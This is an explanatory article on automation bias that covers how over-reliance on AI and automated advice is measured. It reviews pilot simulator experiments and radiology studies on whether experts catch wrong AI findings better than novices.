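# Who over-trusts AI assistants, and how expertise affects catching their errors

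## What over-trust is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking the available evidence oneself. A driver shows it when she follows her navigation app past a road-closed sign. Psychologists first studied the tendency among pilots in the early 1990s. Medical researchers took it up as hospitals acquired software that reads heart traces, marks suspicious spots on scans and proposes prescriptions, and the question now extends to anyone who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis or a legal precedent. Much of the advice is good, and experts often catch more of the bad advice than novices do. But the size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, depends on the kind of expertise and on how researchers count the failures.

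### Over-reliance and its relatives

Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A cook who adds three tablespoons of salt because a chatbot's recipe lists them is over-relying. Both terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates the two because people also rely on a tool to save time or lighten their workload. Attitude and behaviour can even conflict. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes radiologists who rated AI advice as lower in quality but still relied on it. "Over-trust" is an everyday name for the whole problem, but experimenters mostly measure over-reliance.

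A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, for example accepting a spell-checker's "correction" of a correctly spelled surname. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, for example sending a letter that says "form" instead of "from" because the spell-checker did not underline it. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less closely than its failure rate warrants. Someone who never looks outside for deliveries, even though their video doorbell has missed two this month, is complacent. Researchers disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are separate phenomena or two views of the same one. They are usually distinguished by scope, with complacency concerning where people direct their attention and automation bias also covering what they decide after seeing the advice.

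*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) applies the word "bias" only where evidence against the advice was within the person's reach. A pilot who obeys a faulty navigation instruction while his instruments visibly disagree with it may be showing automation bias, but not if he had no conflicting information. The paper distinguishes a weak form, in which the user never looks at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the user looks at it and defers to the machine anyway. It also excludes errors that come from an unreasonable workload, because a person with a few seconds per case has no real opportunity to check anything.

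The condition that contrary evidence be available makes comparisons between novices and experts awkward. When software wrongly calls a mammogram clear, a radiologist can recognize a faint shadow as evidence against it, while a first-year student sees only another grey patch. The evidence is on the student's screen, but she cannot read it. If she accepts the software's answer, she has over-relied on it, but on a strict reading she has not shown bias. Over-reliance is the safer term for such comparisons because it requires only that someone follow a wrong answer.

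### What "experienced" can mean

Domain expertise is knowledge and skill in the subject being judged, such as reading mammograms. Experience with a particular tool is time spent using one system, perhaps long enough to learn where it fails. AI familiarity is broader and means experience with AI tools or knowledge of how they work. A person can have domain expertise without AI familiarity, or the reverse. For example, a radiologist with thirty years of experience may never have used a chatbot.

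Domain expertise and experience with a tool do not seem to have the same effect, though people often call both "experience". Romeo and Conti conclude that professional experience is the most important protection the studies have found, though experts still follow wrong advice some of the time. It is less clear that experience with a tool helps. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), a doctoral thesis that includes a systematic review of 74 studies, cites an experiment in which people who knew a specific system better monitored it less well, apparently because they had got used to it. Familiarity could also improve monitoring by teaching users how often the system errs.

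Greater familiarity with AI may not consistently increase or decrease over-reliance on it. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn in which 9,000 participants classified aeroplanes with AI recommendations. Those who knew least about AI tended to resist the recommendations. Those with moderate knowledge over-relied on them the most, and the best-informed came closest to relying on them appropriately. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a short introduction to AI could make some people worse at catching its errors, at least for a while.

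### Why either group might do worse

The main reason to worry about novices is that they have nothing to compare the advice with. Someone who has already formed a view notices when the software's answer differs from it, but a novice has only the software's answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models present fabricated content in the same fluent, often confident language as everything else. Finding the error therefore takes knowledge of the subject that the novice does not yet have.

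Low self-confidence can also make people rely more on AI. Ibrahim and colleagues describe reliance as depending on how likely the user thinks the model is to be right, how likely she thinks she is to be right herself, and what is at stake. Goddard's review includes a study in which physicians accepted a system's advice more readily when they were less sure of their own diagnosis. This is often sensible. A student who would be right half the time alone does well to follow an AI that is right nine times in ten, although she will over-rely on it in the tenth case, when it is wrong. Confidence is also not much use without skill. In an experiment on reading electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that Romeo and Conti discuss, confidence predicted accuracy among cardiology fellows, doctors in specialist training. The less experienced doctors were more vulnerable to wrong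 automated diagnoses despite their confidence.

The worry about experts is that long experience with a reliable tool gives them good reason to trust it, which also makes its next answer harder to question. Goddard found that highly but not perfectly reliable systems tend to produce complacency, whereas less reliable ones can lead to better human performance. Jovchevski and colleagues mention an experiment in which more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

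Experts also often work under time pressure and on several tasks at once. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts relied more on the AI's estimates when time was short, though those with more professional experience relied on them less. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Time pressure and workload are features of the job rather than the person. A study that compares student volunteers in a quiet laboratory with consultants near the end of a shift, without accounting for these conditions, may attribute their effects to expertise.

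### Ways of counting

Most experiments in this field follow a similar design. Researchers collect cases with known answers, attach automated advice to them, and deliberately make some of the advice wrong. These planted mistakes are called seeded errors. Participants then work through the cases, and the researchers have to decide what to count.

The simplest measures of over-trust are how accurate people are when the AI is wrong and how often they agree with its wrong advice. Romeo and Conti found that the agreement rate was the most common measure in the studies they reviewed. However, it doesn't distinguish people whom the AI misled from people who would have been wrong anyway.

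Goddard's review shows how large that second group can be. She pooled four medical experiments, three on reading electrocardiograms and one on spotting drug-order mistakes, each with a comparison group that did not have the automated output. Clinicians who had the faulty output made the corresponding error on 231 of 427 occasions (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for clinicians without it. Many of the errors in the first group therefore can't be blamed on the software, because clinicians also make them without it. Weighted across the four studies, faulty output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, with a plausible range from 11% to 44%.

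That calculation requires unaided accuracy, which is how often a person is right on the same cases without the AI. *Automation bias* (Gadala, 2017) uses the term in its title for errors that people make with a tool and do not make without it. To measure this, researchers need either a separate group working without the tool or the same people working through the cases twice, once with the tool and once without.

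A more direct approach is to record each person's answer before and after they see the AI's advice. A right-to-wrong switch is a change from a correct first answer to the AI's incorrect one. Goddard calls this a "negative consultation" and argues that it is the clearest measure of automation bias because it excludes people who were already wrong. Four studies in her review reported such switches in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of them, doctors changed from a wrong diagnosis to the correct one in 12% of cases after using the software, and from the correct diagnosis to a wrong one in 6%. Rosbach and colleagues later found a right-to-wrong rate of about 7% among the pathology experts they studied.

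These rates are low partly because they are shares of all cases, including the many in which no such switch could have happened. In Goddard's own experiment, 26 British general practitioners each answered 20 invented prescribing problems, first alone and then with computer advice that was wrong 30% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, but in 5.2% of the 520 answers they switched from right to wrong. A doctor could make such a switch only when the advice was wrong and her first answer was right, which by rough calculation was about 15% of the time. So the doctors gave up about a third of their correct first answers when the advice was wrong.

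Goddard also found that doctors with less clinical experience changed their answers more often but did not make more right-to-wrong switches. This is consistent with less experienced doctors being more open to all advice, good and bad. However, the experiment recorded only about 27 right-to-wrong switches, so a real difference between junior and senior doctors could easily have gone undetected.

The switch measure has other limits. It misses cases in which a person's first answer was wrong and bad advice kept it that way. Rosbach and colleagues left two weeks between the unaided and the aided estimates, so some of their 7% may reflect people's ordinary inconsistency when they judge the same image twice. Committing to a first answer also probably changes how people respond to the advice. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment in which people who saw the AI's suggestion before forming a judgment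 agreed with its errors significantly more often. Plenty of real software shows its answer first, so a switch rate may understate over-trust there.

Where answers are numbers, such as a percentage of tumour cells, some researchers use the weight of advice instead:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 40, sees the AI's 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of zero means she ignored the advice, and a weight of one means she adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, and a study in which general practitioners judging cancer risk with AI moved about 54% of the way on average. The weight measures influence rather than error, and a high weight is good when the AI is right.

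### An invented example

Suppose a group of novices and a group of experts each judge 100 cases that the AI gets wrong. Without the AI, the novices would get 50 right and the experts 80. After seeing the AI's answers, each group abandons 40% of its correct answers and corrects none of its wrong ones.

| Out of 100 cases the AI gets wrong (invented figures) | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the AI | 50 | 80 |
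| Right answers abandoned | 20 | 32 |
| Right with the AI | 30 | 48 |
| Wrong with the AI | 70 | 52 |

These results support three different conclusions about who over-relies more, depending on the measure. Novices over-rely more if the measure is accuracy when the AI is wrong, because they end at 30% and experts at 48%. Experts over-rely more if that accuracy is compared with unaided accuracy, because they lose 32 points and novices lose 20. The rate of switching from a right answer to a wrong one is also higher for experts, at 32% against 20%, when it is calculated over all cases, but it is 40% for both groups when calculated over only the answers that were right at the start.

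The reason is that experts have more to lose: the same 40% takes 32 right answers from them and only 20 from the novices.

Of the novices' 70 errors, 50 would have happened anyway and 20 came from following the AI. Of the experts' 52 errors, 20 would have happened anyway and 32 came from following the AI. A hospital deciding whose work needs a second look should compare the totals, but to learn whose judgment the software is damaging, it should compare the errors that came from following the AI, 20 for novices and 32 for experts.

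### Break-even accuracy

So far the example covers only the cases that the AI gets wrong. Whether people are better off with the tool also depends on how often it is right and how much they gain when it is. Let p be the AI's accuracy, as a share of all cases. Let g be the gain in a group's accuracy, in percentage points, on cases the AI gets right, and h the loss on cases it gets wrong. Then:

net effect = pg − (1 − p)h

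The first term is the help, weighted by how often help arrives, and the second is the harm, weighted in the same way. Setting the two equal gives the break-even accuracy, the AI accuracy at which its help and its harm to a given group of users cancel out:

break-even accuracy = h ÷ (g + h)

In another invented example, a novice gains 15 points when the AI is right and loses 40 when it is wrong, so her break-even accuracy is 40 ÷ 55, or about 73%. An expert gains 5 and loses 20, for a break-even accuracy of 20 ÷ 25, or 80%. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the novice gains 1.25 points on average and the expert loses 1.25.

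The expert needs a better AI than the novice does because her loss from a wrong answer is larger relative to her gain from a right one. Wrong advice harms her half as much as it harms the novice, but right advice helps her only a third as much, because she already knew most of what the AI gets right. The AI therefore has to give the expert at least four right answers to make up for each wrong one, while the novice needs fewer than three.

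Real groups need not follow this order. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants as a whole gained 13.4 points when the AI was right and lost 4.8 when it was wrong, so their break-even accuracy was about 26%. The students among them gained 13.0 points but lost 9.6, for a break-even accuracy of about 42%. The less experienced readers in this experiment therefore needed a more accurate AI. Goddard's general practitioners had a break-even accuracy of about 48%, assuming that all their improvements followed correct advice and all their harmful switches followed wrong advice.

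The formula weights all errors equally, although a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary second scan. It also treats g and h as fixed, but h in particular may grow as the AI improves. Users have frequent reason to check a tool that is wrong in three cases out of ten, as in Goddard's experiment, but very little reason to check one that is wrong once in two hundred. When the more accurate tool does err, its users may lose far more than an experiment with many seeded errors would suggest.

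## Airline pilots and false cockpit warnings

Airline pilots train for years, and their instruments usually give them several ways to check an alert, so they should be among the people least likely to follow a machine that is wrong. But their automation is very reliable, so they have seldom seen it fail. Starting in the early 1990s, psychologists put pilots in flight simulators, planted errors in the automation and counted how many the pilots caught.

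### The engine-shutdown experiments

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, gave crews a simulated engine emergency. Some crews used a paper checklist, and others used electronic ones, including one that sensed the state of the aircraft. The automation indicated severe damage in one engine, while the traditional gauges suggested that the trouble was in the other. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 75% of crews with the self-sensing checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with paper. Since some crews would have made the mistake anyway, the self-sensing checklist accounts for about 50 of the 75 percentage points.

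The experiment also compared crews who carried out the steps from memory with crews who read them from the checklist. Mosier and colleagues concluded that working from memory, like relying on the self-sensing checklist, made the procedure more automatic, which discouraged crews from gathering information before they acted. Knowing a drill by heart is part of being a good pilot, so this was an early sign that expertise could have drawbacks.

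The best-known experiment came six years later. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested about two dozen professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. According to Aviation Today, the experimenters reminded them beforehand that a real engine fire would show up on five other indicators. During the flight, the alerting system displayed a fire warning that the other indicators did not support.

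Every pilot shut down the engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They also made omission errors 55% of the time when the automation failed without an alert, for example when it did not load a change of altitude correctly.

About 67% of the pilots later recalled seeing at least one other sign of fire, although the simulator had shown none. The researchers called this "phantom memory". Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, explains it as a tendency to see what one expects to see. An experienced pilot knows which signs usually accompany a fire warning and can fill them in without looking. However, the pilots gave their accounts after the flight, so they may have based their decision on the warning alone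 and invented the other signs later when explaining it. In either case, an expert's sincere report that she checked is weak evidence that she did.

The experimenters also tried to make some of the pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who already felt more responsible for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make people check more. Or careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable, in which case telling careless pilots that they are responsible may achieve little.

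### The same errors in students

Mosier's collaborator Skitka ran a simpler version of the task with 80 undergraduates who had no flying expertise, and describes it in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. The students sat at a desktop computer and used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to watch a map and a set of gauges, and press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response, while the rest had only the map and gauges.

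The experimenters told the aided students that the aid was imperfect but that the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, although the correct information was on the same screen.

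Because this experiment included a group without the aid, it shows that almost all the events the students missed with the aid were missed because of it. Nobody flew the 1998 scenarios without automation, so the pilots' 55% includes any events they would have missed anyway.

The students over-relied on the aid even though they thought it was less reliable than it was. They guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar margin. Their opinions still mattered somewhat, since students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, while those who felt it let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map made more.

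Still, the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those who didn't. Calculating from Skitka's averages, the aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points on the 88 events it handled correctly and lowered it by about 52 points on the 12 it got wrong. If students had relied on it in the same way, an aid that was right on less than about 80% of events would have left them worse off than no aid at all.

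### Why the pilots' scores are not worse than the students'

Put side by side, the results seem to show that experts over-rely more than novices.

| | Pilots (1998) | Students with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | One engine-fire warning | Six routine instructions |
| Evidence against it | Other fire indicators in the cockpit | Gauges and a map on the same screen |
| Commission errors | 100% | 65% |
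| Omission errors | 55% | 41% |
| Omission errors without automation | Not measured | 3% |

The two groups did such different tasks that the comparison does not support this conclusion. A pilot who ignores a real engine fire may lose the aircraft, whereas a student who ignored a real gauge event lost a point. It can be reasonable to act on weaker evidence when waiting could do so much more harm. The pilots also had years of experience in which fire warnings had been worth taking seriously, while the students first used their aid that day and had been told to expect mistakes from it.

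The error rates were also scored differently, since the pilots' 100% comes from a single event and the students' 65% is an average over six. All but one of the aided students followed at least one wrong instruction, so counting people instead of events brings the students' rate close to the pilots'. But that count makes the students look worse by comparison, because they had six chances to go wrong and the pilots had one. Omission errors are hard to compare because nobody knows whether an altitude change that didn't load is as easy to notice as a gauge in its red zone.

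To learn whether expertise helps, researchers would have to give pilots and novices the same task, and novices cannot fly a simulated 747. The two experiments do show that professional training did not make pilots immune to error, even an error they could describe correctly on a questionnaire.

### What flying experience adds

Comparing pilots with one another avoids some of these difficulties. Jovchevski and colleagues mention an experiment in which more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors, which suggests that experience is a handicap. But pilots with more flying hours also tend to be older and to have spent longer with reliable automation, so any of these three differences could explain the errors.

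Mosier suggests why experience might "work against a pilot". A novice decides when to begin a descent by combining calculations with what she sees outside, while a veteran looks out of the window and recognizes the right moment. This recognition works well for clouds and runways, which look roughly like others the pilot has seen, but badly for computer displays, where one digit or setting can change the meaning of everything else. The pilot has to compare the readings on a display step by step, and a design meant to be taken in at a glance discourages this.

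In 1992, an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg. The pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but they had left the flight computer in another mode, in which the setting "–33" commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The two settings looked very similar on the panel. The pilots misunderstood the automation rather than obeying a false alert, but experienced pilots could overlook either problem because the display looks normal.

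Mosier describes a study of incident reports in which pilots tended to react intuitively to other aircraft in good visibility, but cross-checked their indicators when equipment failed. Experience may therefore do the most harm when a fault does not look like a fault, or when a familiar warning seems to need no diagnosis.

Pilots themselves often worry about their junior colleagues instead. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, a paper on what medicine can learn from aviation, recounts how a senior pilot coined the phrase "children of the magenta line" for younger pilots who depended on the autopilot and the computer-drawn route on their screens. The complaint is mainly about whether these pilots could fly without the automation, which is a separate problem from failing to notice that the automation is wrong.

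### Wrong advice about ice

The fire experiment doesn't show how much worse the pilots did than they would have with no warning system. *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) included that comparison. In the study, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches in which ice built up on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for different responses, and the wrong one can make the aircraft stall, or lose lift. Some pilots had no aid, some had a "status" display that identified the problem, and some had a "command" display that recommended what to do.

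Compared with having no aid, pilots handled the ice better when the advice was correct and worse when it was wrong, so the wrong advice led them into some errors they would have avoided on their own.

Wrong advice was more harmful on the command display, which recommends a response, than on the status display, which shows only where the ice is. That seems plausible, since pilots using the status display still have to think about how to respond. But a follow-up experiment failed to replicate the difference, so designers have little reason to expect that removing the recommendation will solve the problem.

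### Crews, prompts and training

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. To test whether a second person also helps catch an automated aid's mistakes, Skitka had 144 students work alone or in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped watch for events and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

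The pairs did no better than the students working alone. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report in the journal version of the study that working in pairs reduced neither kind of error. One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the task. The second student was also busy with arithmetic, so a partner who only monitored might still help.

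The same experiment compared three sets of instructions. The first group learned that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and the second learned that they must. The third also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The first group followed an average of 3.84 of the aid's six wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the others. Adding the word "Verify" to every message from the aid made no detectable difference.

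Explaining the errors cut commission errors by about a third compared with ordinary instructions, though the trained students still followed more than 40% of the wrong advice. It had no measurable effect on omission errors. The difference probably arises because a wrong instruction gives the user something to check at a particular moment. When the aid fails to announce an event, the user can catch it only by watching the gauges throughout.

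Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001), in *Air Crews and Automation Bias*, tried similar training and prompts with airline pilots flying in pairs. Neither reduced the pilots' errors, although the students had benefited partially. The false engine fire again produced phantom memories among the crews. A short briefing may be too weak to change habits that pilots have built up over years and that the students didn't have. But experiments with professional crews are usually small, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

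### Attention and the limits of practice

A pilot may follow a false warning because she never looks at the other instruments, or because she looks at them and believes the computer anyway. Skitka tried to separate these possibilities with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined that a flight computer was reporting a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The experimenters stated how reliable each source was and asked which engine to shut down.

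The students mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. When the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for the computer. A scenario about a car with an engine-monitoring computer gave the same overall result. Skitka concluded that people who make commission errors probably fail to check the other evidence, rather than checking it and discounting it. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because the students read both readings in a quiet room, while a busy pilot might not check both and would have to decide with a fire alarm ringing.

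In their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explain both complacency and automation bias mainly through attention. An operator with several tasks has to divide her attention among them. If the automated task almost always goes well, she gains little by watching it, so she shifts her attention to the tasks that need it. She may then miss a failure that triggers no alert, or act on an alert without looking at the evidence against it. She can also look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows, so a record of where she looked would not show whether she had checked it.

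Their model contains a feedback loop. Each time the operator skips a check and nothing bad happens, she has a little more reason to skip the next one. If she notices a failure, she becomes more likely to check again. How fast this happens depends on the person, her workload and how reliable and consistent the automation is. The model accounts fairly well for the pilots' behaviour in the fire experiment, since they had been right to believe the display thousands of times in their careers.

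In the student experiment, the aided students did no better at the joystick task than the others, although they should have if the aid had freed attention for it. They also found the experiment just as difficult. They may have withdrawn too little attention from the gauges to improve their tracking, or they may have spent less effort overall.

Time pressure makes checking even harder. Mosier reports an experiment in which pilots diagnosed problems from cockpit information that sometimes conflicted. They generally took longer and double-checked more when they noticed a conflict. But when they had to decide quickly, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses, especially if indicators conflicted.

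Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that practice alone does not remove it. Their feedback loop suggests that this is because people who spend hours with a reliable system mostly learn not to check it. A pilot can therefore become much better at flying the aircraft without becoming any better at catching the computer's rare mistakes. Practice that includes failures, by contrast, gives the operator a reason to keep checking.

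## Scan readers given wrong AI findings

Radiologists' experience is easier to study than pilots', because a trainee and a specialist with fifteen years' experience can read the same scan with the same software, while a novice cannot fly a simulated 747. In several small experiments since 2023, trainees accepted more of the software's mistakes than specialists did, but some larger studies of radiologists found that experience gave little or no protection.

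### Wrong categories on mammograms

In the best-known of these experiments, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and grade each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Roughly, categories 1 and 2 mean the radiologist sees nothing worrying, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. Doctors use the category to help decide what to do next, so a wrong one can lead to a needless biopsy or a missed tumour.

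The radiologists saw a suggested category beside each mammogram. They believed it came from a new AI system, but the researchers had supplied it themselves. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
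|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups did about equally well, so testing readers only on such cases would not show which were the most experienced. On the 12 wrong suggestions, inexperienced readers gave the correct category two or three times on average, and very experienced readers five or six times. Even the very experienced readers were therefore wrong more often than not. In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch says he expected the less experienced readers to be swayed but was surprised that the very experienced ones were too.

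The middle group's poor result suggests that general experience in radiology is not enough. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives the three groups' average experience as 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives their average time reading mammograms as 5 months, 13 months and nearly 11 years. The middle group had almost twice the novices' general experience but was still fairly new to mammograms, and it resisted the wrong suggestions only slightly better. The protection may therefore come from practice with one kind of image, though five specialists are too few to be sure.

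The inexperienced readers also had a reason to defer to the AI. They rated its accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The AI was right on 38 of the 50 mammograms, or 76%, but a reader who cannot spot its mistakes is unlikely to find this out.

The experiment's main weakness is that nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. The specialists may have read more of them correctly on their own, so the results do not show which group the wrong suggestions harmed more.

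The experiment does measure how far the suggestions moved people overall. If the two sets of mammograms were equally hard, the last column of the table is the sum of the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice in the break-even formula. That total was about 60 points for the novices and 37 for the specialists. Dratsch and colleagues also found that when the system suggested too high a category, the novices leaned towards it significantly more than either of the other groups.

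The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to ordinary screening. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI was simulated, that its error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The high error rate may have made the readers more careful than they would be with a real product.

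### Small errors and large ones

A team led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan did include unaided readings. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI and later with it, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The team had moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one BI-RADS category to make the errors believable.

When the advice appeared first, the two least experienced readers followed the altered recommendations in 41.7% of cases (25 of 60) and the two most experienced in 30.0% (18 of 60). When it appeared after the radiologist's own reading, the least experienced switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 38.3% of cases and the most experienced in 28.3%. This second gap would presumably be wider as a share of correct first answers, because the most experienced readers had more of them. But with so few cases and only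 two readers in each group, one unusually trusting trainee could account for the first gap.

The gap was much larger in an experiment with cruder errors. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. ChatGPT had drafted the cases, and two breast radiologists had corrected them and agreed on the right answers. For each case, half of the residents saw a sensible AI estimate of the cancer risk, and the other half saw one that differed from it by 33 to 80 percentage points.

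Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was sensible, but in 45.3% when it was misleading. Those in their last two years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 90.7% and 89.3%. The difference was largest for cancers whose risk the AI had underestimated. Junior residents' accuracy on these fell from 92% to 48%, while senior residents' accuracy did not fall.

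The descriptions already stated the findings, so the junior residents' errors cannot have come from overlooking a faint shadow. They either did not know what the findings implied or gave the AI's percentage more weight. They did sense that something was off, since their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 3 out of 5 when it was misleading and 4 when it was sensible. The senior residents distinguished the two more sharply, with medians of 1 and 5.

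Expertise may therefore help most against large errors. A specialist who is unsure whether a mammogram belongs in category 3 or 4 has little reason to reject software that picks the wrong one, but she can tell that a 10% risk of cancer is much too low for an obviously malignant lump. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this. The second also did not include any cases without AI or test whether the residents could have read the images themselves.

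### Real mistakes from a commercial product

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used real errors made by a commercial product. Such software searches scans of the brain's blood vessels for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed. It sometimes flags harmless features instead, such as a loop in a vessel or a small side branch. The researchers collected ten scans with at least one such false flag and ten on which the software had correctly marked an aneurysm and made no false flags.

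Nine readers in Munich took part: three residents with no more than a year in neuroradiology (the reading of brain and spine scans), three qualified radiologists and three qualified neuroradiologists. Each read all 20 scans twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. The readers did not know the study's purpose or how many flags were false. Before starting, they saw five examples in which the software was right, and the researchers told them to look at its marks before the original images.

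The readers rated each stretch of artery on a four-point scale from "certainly not present" to "certainly present". The table shows the share of falsely flagged places that they confidently cleared.

| Rated "certainly not present" | Without AI | With the false flag |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% (19 of 30) | 23.3% (7 of 30) |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% (18 of 30) | 46.7% (14 of 30) |
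| Very experienced | 63.3% (19 of 30) | 63.3% (19 of 30) |

The groups did almost equally well without the software, so this result avoids the problem that experts have more correct answers to lose. On balance, the false flags lowered the inexperienced readers' confidence in 12 of the 19 places they had cleared, but had no overall effect on the very experienced readers. The drop in the middle group was small enough to be due to chance.

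Some of the inexperienced readers' ratings probably moved only from certainty to mild doubt, but even doubt affects patient care. These readers recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 9 of the falsely flagged places without the software and for 21 with it. The very experienced readers recommended 8 without it and 6 with it. All three groups also read faster with the software. The inexperienced readers saved about a minute per scan and the very experienced readers about 36 seconds, so the software changed how the very experienced readers worked even though they did not adopt its false findings.

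The neuroradiologists may be less resistant to wrong AI findings in a real hospital. Some of the more experienced readers told the researchers that in practice they might order a follow-up for an AI finding they thought was wrong, for fear of being sued if it turned out to be right. They would then be over-relying on the AI without trusting it much.

Each group had only three people, so the results are weak evidence about specialists and trainees in general. The statistical tests compared individual ratings, and thirty ratings from three residents provide less evidence than thirty ratings from thirty residents would.

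### Gains and false alarms in 1,000 patients

The trainees who were misled by the false flags also benefited most from the true ones. To compare the two effects, suppose each group reads the scans of 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have an aneurysm. This matches the 2% prevalence that Kim and colleagues cite for the population.

With the software, the inexperienced readers' sensitivity (the share of patients with an aneurysm whom they correctly identified) rose from 0.69 to 1.00, but their specificity (the share of patients without one whom they correctly cleared) fell from 0.81 to 0.66. They would therefore find all 20 aneurysm patients instead of about 14, but would also raise false alarms for 34% of the 980 healthy patients instead of 19%, which is 333 people instead of 186.

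The very experienced readers' sensitivity slipped from 0.97 to 0.94 and their specificity rose from 0.88 to 0.94.

| Per 1,000 patients, 20 with an aneurysm | Inexperienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Aneurysm patients found without AI | 13.8 | 19.4 |
| Aneurysm patients found with AI | 20.0 | 18.8 |
| Change | +6.2 | −0.6 |
| False alarms without AI | 186 | 118 |
| False alarms with AI | 333 | 59 |
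| Change | +147 | −59 |

On these figures, the inexperienced readers find about six more patients with aneurysms but raise 147 more false alarms, roughly 24 for each extra patient found. The specialists find almost the same number of aneurysms as before and raise about 59 fewer false alarms.

Only the inexperienced readers' gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. Their loss of specificity and both of the specialists' changes could be due to chance. The false-alarm figures are noisy enough that the moderately experienced group had a lower specificity without AI (0.70) than the residents did.

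The figure of 147 extra false alarms is also far too high for ordinary practice. Half of the scans in Kim and colleagues' set had no aneurysm, and the software had wrongly flagged all of them. They cite a typical specificity of 83.5% for this kind of software, at which it would wrongly flag only about 162 of the 980 healthy patients. If the inexperienced readers lost the same 15 points of specificity on those scans and did no worse on the rest, they would raise about 24 extra false alarms.

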